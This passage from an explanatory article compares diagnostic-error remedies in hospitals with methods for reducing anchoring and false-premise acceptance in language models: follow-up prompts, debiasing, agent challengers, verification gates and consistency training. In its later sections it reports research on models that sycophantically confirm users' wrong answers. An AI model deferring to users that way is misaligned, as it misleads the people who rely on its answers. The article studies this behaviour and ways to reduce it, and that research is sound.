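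The software's first version responded poorly to changes in a patient's condition. Experts reviewed ten cases and agreed with its flag in seven, but in six cases the flag stayed the same when they judged that the risk was rising. One 65-year-old man with unexplained abdominal pain got worse and died during a 12-day stay, and the experts concluded that his green flag should have changed. The developers then added data that become available during a hospital stay and allowed factors to have different weights.

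In *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error*, Lam, Dalal and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would take a time-out for randomly chosen patients. The clinicians said yes for 7% of low-risk cases, 25% of moderate-risk cases and 54% of high-risk cases. This suggests that the algorithm's risk ratings made sense to them, although they answered for only 43 of the 99 patients. Agreement with clinicians is also a poor test of a tool meant to catch errors they haven't noticed.

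A later study compared the flags with actual errors. Goyal, Dalal and colleagues, in *Performance of an Ehr-Embedded Prediction Algorithm for Identifying Diagnostic Errors*, had experts review 175 cases at a community hospital, of which 16 involved a harmful diagnostic error. The high-risk category had a sensitivity of 0.63, meaning that it included 63% of the cases with harmful errors. Its specificity was 0.50, meaning that it left out half of the cases without them. These rates imply the following counts:

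| | Harmful error | No harmful error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10 | about 80 | about 90 |
| Low or moderate risk | 6 | about 79 | about 85 |

About nine in ten high-risk patients therefore had no harmful error. The software did little better than chance, since choosing 90 patients at random would have included about eight of the 16 errors. A team that took a time-out for every high-risk patient would review half the ward and still miss six harmful errors.

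When Goyal and colleagues raised or lowered a patient's risk according to how uncertain the admission or discharge diagnosis was, sensitivity rose to 0.75 and specificity to 0.64. But this adjustment brings back some of the original problem, because a wrong diagnosis written with confidence would lower the patient's apparent risk. A hospital also can't use a discharge diagnosis to decide whether to call a time-out earlier in the stay.

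Even an accurate high-risk flag would work only if doctors acted on it. Garber and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may dismiss the flag, and that others may distrust the software or rarely open the dashboard. They recommend training and coaching alongside the tool.

A simpler approach is to require a review after a specific event. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018), primary care clinicians were prompted to reconsider the diagnosis when a patient returned to urgent care within two weeks. A similar rule in the emergency department would have prompted a review of the headache patient's diagnosis well before the sixth visit. *Training Hospitalists to Conduct Peer-to-Peer Diagnostic Cross-Checks* describes another approach, in which a colleague discusses the diagnosis with the treating doctor after a rapid response team has been called to the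 patient. A colleague who did not make the diagnosis may find it easier to question, but a review that follows an emergency may come too late to prevent harm.

### What structured handovers change

I-PASS, the handover format with the strongest evidence, tells clinicians what to pass on. The letters stand for:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is
- Patient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan
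- Action list: what the next clinician needs to do
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and how to respond
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming clinician repeats the main points back

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on the introduction of a handover programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents attended a workshop, practised handovers and received feedback from senior doctors. The researchers compared admissions from the six months before the programme with those from the six months after its introduction, 10,740 in total. Nurses searched records and staff reports for possible errors, and two physicians classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

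| Type of error | Before, per 100 admissions | After, per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed the patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Wrong, delayed or missed diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| History or physical examination | 0.8 | 0 |
| Medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The researchers measured diagnostic errors separately, and these fell by 36%. The changes in medication and procedure errors were not significant. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient, so the improvement did not require the extra time that discouraged the Illinois residents.

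The result is encouraging but does not prove that I-PASS caused the fall. The study had no comparison group during the same months, and the nurses who searched for errors knew whether the programme had started. The fall in history and examination errors from 43 to zero may partly reflect a change in what they recorded. The search could also miss a wrong diagnosis that everyone accepted until the patient went home. Unpreventable harm stayed almost constant, which supports a real effect because it suggests that the patients were not simply healthier in the second period. But three of the nine hospitals showed no significant fall in errors, although handovers improved at all nine.

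Later results are mixed. Healthcare Innovation (2022) reports that handover-related harm fell by 47% after 32 hospitals adopted I-PASS. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), that study relied on harm reported by residents, who may have noticed or reported problems differently after the training. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight of nine measures of handover quality had improved after 18 months, but readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly.

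None of the five parts of I-PASS is specifically for stating how certain the diagnosis is or which alternatives remain. Starmer and colleagues checked written handovers for nine items, including illness severity, allergies and recent test results, but not diagnostic uncertainty. A clinician could therefore complete every section and still pass on a guess as a fact. Repeating the summary back confirms that the receiver heard it correctly, not that it is true, although it may give the receiver a chance to ask questions.

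AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says that clinicians must explicitly manage diagnostic uncertainty when a patient moves between teams. *Declaring uncertainty* describes how a children's hospital does this by identifying patients with an uncertain diagnosis so that the whole care team knows. Similarly, the last step of the Brigham card is for clinicians to record their uncertainty and current reasoning for the next reader.

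The contingency section of I-PASS can also help when the sender uses it to question the diagnosis. The first clinician might have said of the headache patient, "probably migraine, but she has no earlier history of it; if she becomes drowsy or is no better in two hours, look for another cause". The second clinician would then have known that the drowsiness was a warning sign. If the first clinician had said only "repeat the migraine drugs if the pain returns", the handover would still have followed the format, but it would have strengthened belief in the wrong diagnosis.

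## Do pauses, challenges and second checks work on language models?

Most of the medical remedies have a counterpart in scaffolding, the prompts, tools, checks and extra model calls that developers put around a model without changing its weights. Asking a model to reconsider its answer, or warning it about bias, has brought small and inconsistent gains. The largest gains came from removing misleading text before the model answered and from checking an agent's work against a reliable source before the next agent used it. Both were easier in these experiments than they would be in practice, because the misleading text was easy to recognise or the researchers already had the correct figures.

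### Asking "could you be wrong?"

The simplest pause is a follow-up question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions and then followed up with "Could you be wrong?" One question came from a test by Griot and colleagues about the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. It asked which of four kinds of people had a higher rate of "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". The model could also answer "none of the above" or "I don't know", but it chose one of the four. After the follow-up, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. It also recognised that a disease Hills had just invented was fictional, so it had not simply read about the trick during training.

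GPT-4o therefore had enough information to reject the false presupposition, but it used that information only when prompted. In Griot and colleagues' original test, it recognised the limits of its knowledge more often than any other model tested, but still only 3.7% of the time.

Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, and found much the same with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. But these were demonstrations with no accuracy scores, and Hills chose questions where the first answer had a known flaw. A model asked whether it could be wrong may also say yes after a correct answer and then abandon that answer. To find out whether asking helps overall, a researcher would have to ask after both right and wrong answers.

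The idea comes from research on people. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people estimated an answer, considered how they might be wrong and estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining the first with an ordinary second guess. The method suits numbers because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but two competing diagnoses cannot be averaged, so someone still has to choose between them.

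Early research on models was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models often became less accurate when they reviewed their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on stopping the review as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so a review improves its accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

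Results since then have depended on the model. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) took two-choice questions about finance, medicine and law and added sentences that favoured the wrong answer, such as "Most people think the correct answer is Option B". They tried several methods, including Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. Reflexion raised GPT-4o's average accuracy in all three fields, by 7 to 12 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, it lowered accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the weaker results arose because the feedback itself contained the bias.

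Newer models can also check their work while reasoning, but this has helped with only some inherited errors. More reasoning reduced the drop in GPT-5's performance when a clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning did little, however, to stop naturally occurring errors in another agent's message from overriding correct answers.

### Warning a model about bias

A warning is even easier to use than a follow-up question, because a developer can add it to every prompt. In *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Choudhury and Saha (2026) tested a warning to focus on clinical evidence and ignore writing style and patient background unless clinically relevant. ("SDoH" stands for social determinants of health, such as access to care.) They used 300 multiple-choice cases, each written in three patient voices with the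 same correct answer. A case counted as sensitive to voice if the model answered at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly.

The warning barely affected the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, which has 7 billion parameters. Its share of sensitive cases fell from 32.0% to 31.7%, and its accuracy from 56.3% to 56.2%. The share fell from 42.3% to 39.7% for the middle model but rose from 36.7% to 43.0% for the smallest. Using a larger model made more difference than adding the warning. All three models are small and old, and no doctor checked that the three versions of each case were medically equivalent. The result still resembles the failure of the ECG bias checklist, which also warned of bias without identifying where it was.

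A warning worked better in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. It raised average accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and field, by about 8 percentage points overall. The misleading text there was probably easier to ignore because it stood in its own sentence and had nothing to do with the facts of the question, whereas a patient's voice runs through the whole description.

Lyu and colleagues also developed a more thorough method, based partly on the work of Croskerry and colleagues on how clinicians can correct their own biases. It has three steps, each carried out by the model:

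1. Split the prompt into sentences and decide whether each one contains a bias.
2. Name the kind of bias.
3. Rewrite the prompt to remove it, then return to the first step until no bias remains.

The model then answers the rewritten prompt. The table shows average accuracy on the medical questions across three kinds of misleading sentence and a version that combines all three.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
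|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 26.9% | 32.3% | 50.1% | 54.0% |
| Warning about bias | 41.1% | 43.3% | 51.5% | 53.3% |
| One rewrite of the prompt, without naming the bias | 65.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 52.7% |
| Repeated steps, with the bias named | 77.6% | 89.8% | 91.8% | 80.3% |

For three of the four models, simply rewriting the prompt produced most of the gain. The extra steps helped most with the smallest model and with prompts that contained several misleading sentences. Naming the bias also seems to have helped, since GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 66.8% without that step.

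With this method, the model gives its final answer from a prompt that no longer contains the misleading remark, whereas a doctor who identifies such a remark has already read it. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that bias awareness, which has mostly failed with doctors, works on models. A closer medical counterpart is the emergency physician who examines the patient before reading the triage note.

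The test was also easier than a real handover. Every added sentence was irrelevant to the question and favoured the wrong answer, so deleting it removed nothing useful. Because each question had only two options, a model could have scored 100% by always choosing the one the sentence did not favour. A colleague's diagnosis, by contrast, is usually informative and often right. Hiding correct messages lowered the scores of Gong and colleagues' receivers by more than 20 percentage points, and a method that strips out every suggestion would risk the same loss.

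### Slower thinking

A number can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. To measure this in models, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions with the help of an AI model for *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In 60 of them, the anchor concerned the quantity being estimated. For instance, a model first had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate the number. In the other 40, the anchor was an irrelevant number, such as the result on a slot machine before a question about a pelican's weight.

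For the first kind, the researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, then calculated

anchoring index = |median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median answers of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, the change had to be statistically significant and average more than 20% of the original answer.

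By these rules, the 11 models were anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, 22% for Qwen3 and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o had a rate of 27% without extended reasoning. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

A better test is to change how one model answers, as Huang and colleagues did with each of two small models. In their two-stage method, the model first sets out a standard for judging the question and then uses it to answer.

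| Method | Anchored questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Anchored questions, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully and cautiously | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Another turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Background facts about the topic | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Overall, two-stage reasoning produced the largest improvement, but only for Llama. Its effect depended on the kind of anchor. When the anchor concerned the quantity in question, the method cut Llama's rate from 38.3% to 19.0% and Qwen's from 43.3% to 34.5%. When the anchor was an irrelevant number, Llama's rate rose from 29.0% to 33.3% and Qwen's from 35.0% to 50.0%. An inherited diagnosis is more like the first kind, because it is a proposed answer to the question the receiver has to settle. The method therefore seems to help where it would be most useful, though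 the evidence comes from 60 questions and two old models.

Telling the model to think carefully slightly worsened its anchoring, much as telling residents to slow down made them take longer without making them more accurate. The two-stage method gave the model a specific task to do before answering, as guided reflection does for doctors. But Huang and colleagues measured how far answers moved, not how accurate they were, so a model that ignored a helpful anchor would score better on this test while giving worse estimates.

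### An appointed challenger

A hospital team can ask one member to argue against the working diagnosis. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, built an early version of this arrangement with GPT-4 Turbo. They collected 15 published cases in which bias had led to a wrong diagnosis and added one unpublished case. Each description stopped where the real doctors had gone wrong.

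One agent played a junior resident who gave the first diagnosis. A second resident acted as devil's advocate, looking for inconsistencies and proposing alternatives, and a recorder summarised the discussion. Two larger teams added either a specialist or a senior doctor who discussed cognitive biases. The researchers ran every case five times with each team.

| Team | First diagnosis correct | Correct after discussion |
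|---|---|---|
| Two residents and a recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| The same team with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| The same team with a senior doctor who discussed bias | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |

One case contained something close to an inherited false premise. A young woman's chest X-ray was described as showing nothing acutely wrong, although her lung had partly collapsed. The agents first diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, but after discussion the team with the senior doctor reached the right diagnosis in all five runs.

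The rise from 0% to 76% greatly overstates the value of the devil's advocate. Ke and colleagues had told the first resident to make swift assumptions, which would lower the starting score. They judged the first diagnosis on a single answer but accepted either of two answers after the discussion. Every team included a devil's advocate, so there was no comparison without one. A single agent given a second attempt and allowed two answers might have produced much of the same gain. The difference between the best and worst teams is also small enough to be due to chance, particularly since the 80 runs covered only 16 cases.

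Microsoft later built a much stronger system. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request, as the simulated patient with the heart attack did. The exercise therefore tests both which evidence a system looks for and how it interprets that evidence.

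Microsoft's "orchestrator" has one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

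With OpenAI's o3 model, results were as follows:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel of five roles | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel saved a lot of money, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, while the gain from combining several panels was. Across models from several companies, the system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with larger gains for weaker models. The single panel brought no significant gain in accuracy for the two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Models that already consider several diagnoses may benefit less from being prompted to do so.

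Nori and colleagues did not test the panel without Dr. Challenger, so that role's contribution is unknown. They credit it after reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that in these cases the panel often looked for evidence against its first idea, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first idea. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning and ordered a brain scan. In the panel, the doctor who kept the list of diagnoses, rather than Dr. Challenger, raised the possibility of a poison within the hospital, and a question about hand sanitizer then settled the diagnosis.

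In one published transcript, the panel's leading explanation for a woman's breathlessness and swelling was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour the rare Erdheim–Chester disease. After a blood test for IgG4-related disease came back normal, the panel ordered leg X-rays and a biopsy, which supported Erdheim–Chester. But that disease was already second on the panel's list, and the normal blood test would have moved it up even without the challenge.

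To isolate the challenger's effect, researchers would need to run the same panel with that role replaced by an equally long turn without instructions to disagree. They would also need to start some cases with another doctor's wrong diagnosis. Microsoft's cases start without one, so the only early ideas the panel had to resist were its own.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, having several agents debate an answer lowered average accuracy in nine of 12 comparisons, probably because the agents had all read the same misleading sentence and repeated it to each other. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that also uses debate. An "Angel" defends a diagnosis, a "Devil" attacks it and a judge decides whether to keep, change or discard it. The system debates only diagnoses marked as ambiguous, so a wrong diagnosis that wasn't marked could escape the challenge, just as it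 can escape a time-out that doctors call only when they feel unsure.

### Starting again with all the facts

A model can create its own momentum by guessing too early in a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message would say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's progress to 12 snowballs an hour.

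The researchers ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models, on six kinds of task that included writing code and database queries. Average performance was about 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Performance fell even in conversations with only two turns. The gap arose even though models that received the instruction in pieces often had several chances to answer, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one answer was right.

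Most of the loss came from unreliability, which Laban and Hayashi measured as the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task. The best runs were only slightly worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap grew a lot. Models often filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a full solution too soon and then relied on it when new facts arrived. This combines premature closure with anchoring, and the wrong premise comes from the model's own earlier reply.

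Two further tests help explain the problem. In one, models received all the pieces together as a list in a new conversation. They did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so splitting up the text had not removed important information. In the other, the user revealed the pieces one by one as before, then repeated them all in a final message. This recovered only some of the lost performance. The final message contained everything the model needed, but the model's earlier attempts were still in the context.

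Starting over therefore works better than adding a reminder, at least when someone can collect all the facts and leave out the earlier conclusions. In medicine, this would mean giving a second doctor the patient's findings without the first doctor's diagnosis. Starting over is easy with a model, but someone has to choose what to carry over, and a summary written by the same model may present an early assumption as a fact.

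The simulated users always supplied enough information in the end and never behaved unexpectedly. Laban and Hayashi therefore think that real conversations would cause larger losses, although a real user might also notice a mistake and point it out. All 15 models date from before mid-2025, so the loss may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### A gate between agents

A verification gate checks one agent's work before it reaches the next agent. It is closer to a true forcing function than a prompt is, because the receiving agent cannot skip it. The gate picks out claims it can test, compares them with a reference such as a source document or a set of rules, and passes the message on, corrects it or stops the process.

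Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested gates in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. After it finished, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures across 140 questions, mostly by 15% to 40%.

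In one example, a false figure of $71.2 billion replaces the correct figure of $63.1 billion for Boeing's costs. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent. Each step makes the false figure seem better supported without adding any evidence for it.

False figures were harder to catch later in the process. GPT-4o, auditing without the filings, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A stronger model, Qwen3.5, flagged 87.0% at the first stage. Models caught absurd percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a wrong amount can still be plausible for a large company. A reviewer who has only the discharge letter faces the same problem with a plausible wrong diagnosis.

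The gates used a simple program, not a language model, to compare each number with reference values, allowing a difference of up to 2%. When the program found a false figure, it added a correction for the next agent.

| Checking | False figures that survived | Reports free of false figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

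Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. However, the final check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. A real system could send the report back for revision. In a separate run without gates, a similar program detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final report, compared with 91.9% at the first stage. Checking early therefore helps, but the large difference in the table also depends on whether a later agent could act on the result.

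The same caution applies to their mathematical model. It multiplies the share of false figures that each gate failed to flag:

share that survives = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This predicts that 10.6% should survive, somewhat below the measured 16.2%. The third gate's catch rate is low partly because only 24.6% of the false figures remained in the text when it ran. Each share is calculated from all 346 false figures, including those that earlier gates had already helped to remove. Singh and Pawar take the rising numbers as evidence that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative.

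Putting the first gate as early as possible is still sound advice. That gate flagged 261 false figures, and the two later gates added only five new ones. The later gates also flagged many of the same figures again, which suggests that agents did not always follow the first correction. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the false figure disappeared but the correct one never replaced it. Supplying the correct value directly might work better than attaching a note, though Singh and Pawar did not test this.

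Few handoffs come with a list of correct values, so a gate may have to check rules instead. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that compares each handoff with a "contract", such as a maximum discount or the payout an insurance policy allows. In one simulated claim, it stopped a payment of €1,310 when the policy allowed €810. Like Singh and Pawar's gate, the system uses no language model. It can't catch a false statement that breaks no rule, such as a wrong but well-formed diagnosis.

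Elina tested the system in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six, but its scoring had counted many mistaken stops as successes. When Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand, 58 had caught a real defect, one was a justified request for help and 35 were false alarms. In eight of the false alarms, the gate mistook a legitimate empty answer, such as no declared allergies, for missing information. If false alarms count as failed work, the system did worse than no checking in four of the six workflows.

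In Elina's trials where the gate made no unexplained stops, scores rose by 8% to 29% in five workflows and by less than 1% in software development. The software agents could repeatedly go back to the original specification, so they often corrected errors without the gate. A gate is likely to be most useful just before a handoff after which the next agent can no longer see the source, as when Singh and Pawar's researcher passed figures to an analyst with no access to the filings. Elina did not test this by comparing different positions for the gate.

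## Can training teach a model to question what it is given?

Training can make a model much less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but several of the methods tested so far also make it less likely to follow a right one. In medical education, lessons in being wary of bias mostly made no difference, while practice in telling similar diseases apart helped residents avoid errors, but only about those diseases. Most of the training methods for models resemble the lessons in wariness, though a few come closer to teaching a model to tell a sound premise from a false one.

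### Where the habit comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Many then add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that people rate highly.

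Pretraining could teach premise acceptance because most premises in ordinary writing are true. When a writer asks what year a treaty was signed, the treaty nearly always exists, and the next sentence gives the year. The model therefore sees few examples of anyone disputing the question. This is hard to test on a whole pretraining corpus, but an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, produced the same effect on a small scale. They fine-tuned models on exchanges in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, was always right, and received confirmation. Many of the models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6). Africa and Mani left out the runs in which this did not happen, so the experiment shows only that training on true premises can create the habit.

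Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy and could add to the habit, but training without any ratings can also make a model agree more. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that fine-tuning on instructions made the smallest of Google's PaLM models repeat a user's opinion 26% more often. They suggest that instruction data may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

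Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When every training problem was solvable and only the right answer earned a reward, the models had nothing to gain by checking for missing facts, and they became worse at handling problems that lacked one. One model's score on these problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7, and a larger model's fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

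To separate the influence of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on either its own instruction data or the other's, with three random starting points for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring and framing, and tested whether the resulting models were more alike when they shared pretraining or when they shared instruction data.

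Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers grouped the models by each and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 for pretraining and 0.028 for instruction data. The result was similar for two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Fine-tuning was still necessary for some biases to appear. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. On one measure of it, both original models scored close to zero after pretraining, but after fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction as the original. Pretraining seems to have set a tendency that fine-tuning brought out.

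A silhouette score of 0.104 indicates only loose groups, and the two main models also differ in size and design, so any effect of those differences would be attributed to pretraining. The researchers did not test false premises or swap preference ratings. More direct evidence comes from work on hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that the parts of a model that carry a hint through to its answer already exist after pretraining, and that later training changes how strongly they act.

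### Opinions that carry no information

An early remedy was to train a model on many examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. Wei and colleagues took labelled sentences from 17 public datasets and turned them into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They invented a professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, whether or not it was true, and trained the model to give the correct answer.

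The researchers removed from the training data every claim that a model got wrong when no opinion was present. If a model can't classify a claim correctly, the right answers are effectively random to it, and it can't learn that a claim's truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data and almost perfectly after training on filtered data.

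The researchers tested the models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all such sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user did. After training, the larger models rejected them in both cases, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model accepted every wrong sum. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often after training.

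Scores on two general tests did not fall. But the researchers did not test correct sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them as correct even without a user's opinion, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored perfectly. The training resembles a lesson in wariness, since its rule concerns the speaker rather than the subject. The filter adds the condition, which also applies to doctors, that such a rule helps only people who know enough to answer without the suggestion.

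### The same answer with and without a hint

Consistency training needs no correct answers at all. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it at Google DeepMind on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only a question, and the wrapped prompt adds a misleading hint. The model first answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to give the same answer y to the wrapped one. It does so by reducing

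loss = −log p(y | wrapped prompt)

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to that answer.

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4" and the model answers B. The wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" If the hint lowers the probability of B to 0.4, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Training adjusts the weights until B becomes more likely again. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

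The formula does not include the correct answer, so the method preserves whatever a model does without a hint, good or bad. If the model had answered A (5) to the clean prompt, the same training would teach it to insist on 5 even to a user who suggested 4.

A second version compares the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It reduces the average of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

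where h stands for the numbers the model computes at a given point in the text and h₀ for those it computed before training. The average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share. Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three collections and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | What training matched | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Correct on MMLU without a hint |
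|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Answers | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Internal numbers | 48.9% → 64.0% | 61.0% → 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Internal numbers | 67.8% → 80.1% | 81.4% → 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Internal numbers | 86.0% → 86.7% | 90.3% → 87.8% |

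The smaller models improved by 12 to 15 percentage points and usually kept their accuracy on sound questions. Gemini, the strongest model, had less to gain and lost a little accuracy. It did much worse when the researchers trained it on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy without a hint fell to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. Training a model on its own answers avoids both problems.

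These tests used new questions but the same kind of hint, and every hint was wrong. Gupta and colleagues addressed both limitations in a study of two small models and four versions of consistency training. They took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added one that named either the right answer or another wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the right hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones.

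Training may have made right hints lose influence along with wrong ones partly because 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong. The researchers also tried a version that used the correct answers. When a hint was right, they kept the training targets that were right and corrected those that were wrong. This mostly weakened the training, and right and wrong hints still lost influence together.

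The protection also carried over only weakly to five other kinds of misleading cue, such as an earlier wrong answer planted in the conversation. Every hint in training came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two versions that work on a model's internals removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. This matters for agent handoffs, where the sender's conclusion may come after the evidence. Resetting the parts of the model that carry hints corrected most of the remaining errors, so training had weakened this mechanism without removing it.

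Accuracy without hints fell by at most five percentage points. The models had 2 and 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason first may behave differently. Still, the result is close to what we would expect if general wariness worked. Wariness had little effect in medical students but has a clear effect in models, perhaps because training changes the weights that produce every answer, while a doctor has to remember a seminar at the right moment.

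Consistency training can make a model more sycophantic if it is already sycophantic. Africa and Mani applied seven methods that reward self-agreement to models they had made sycophantic. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Some of the methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. If sycophantic answers tend to score highest, generating more answers to choose from makes the model more sycophantic. Although the sycophancy in these models was artificial, a developer would have reason to check a model's clean answers before training it to repeat them.

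### Rewards for resisting a wrong cue

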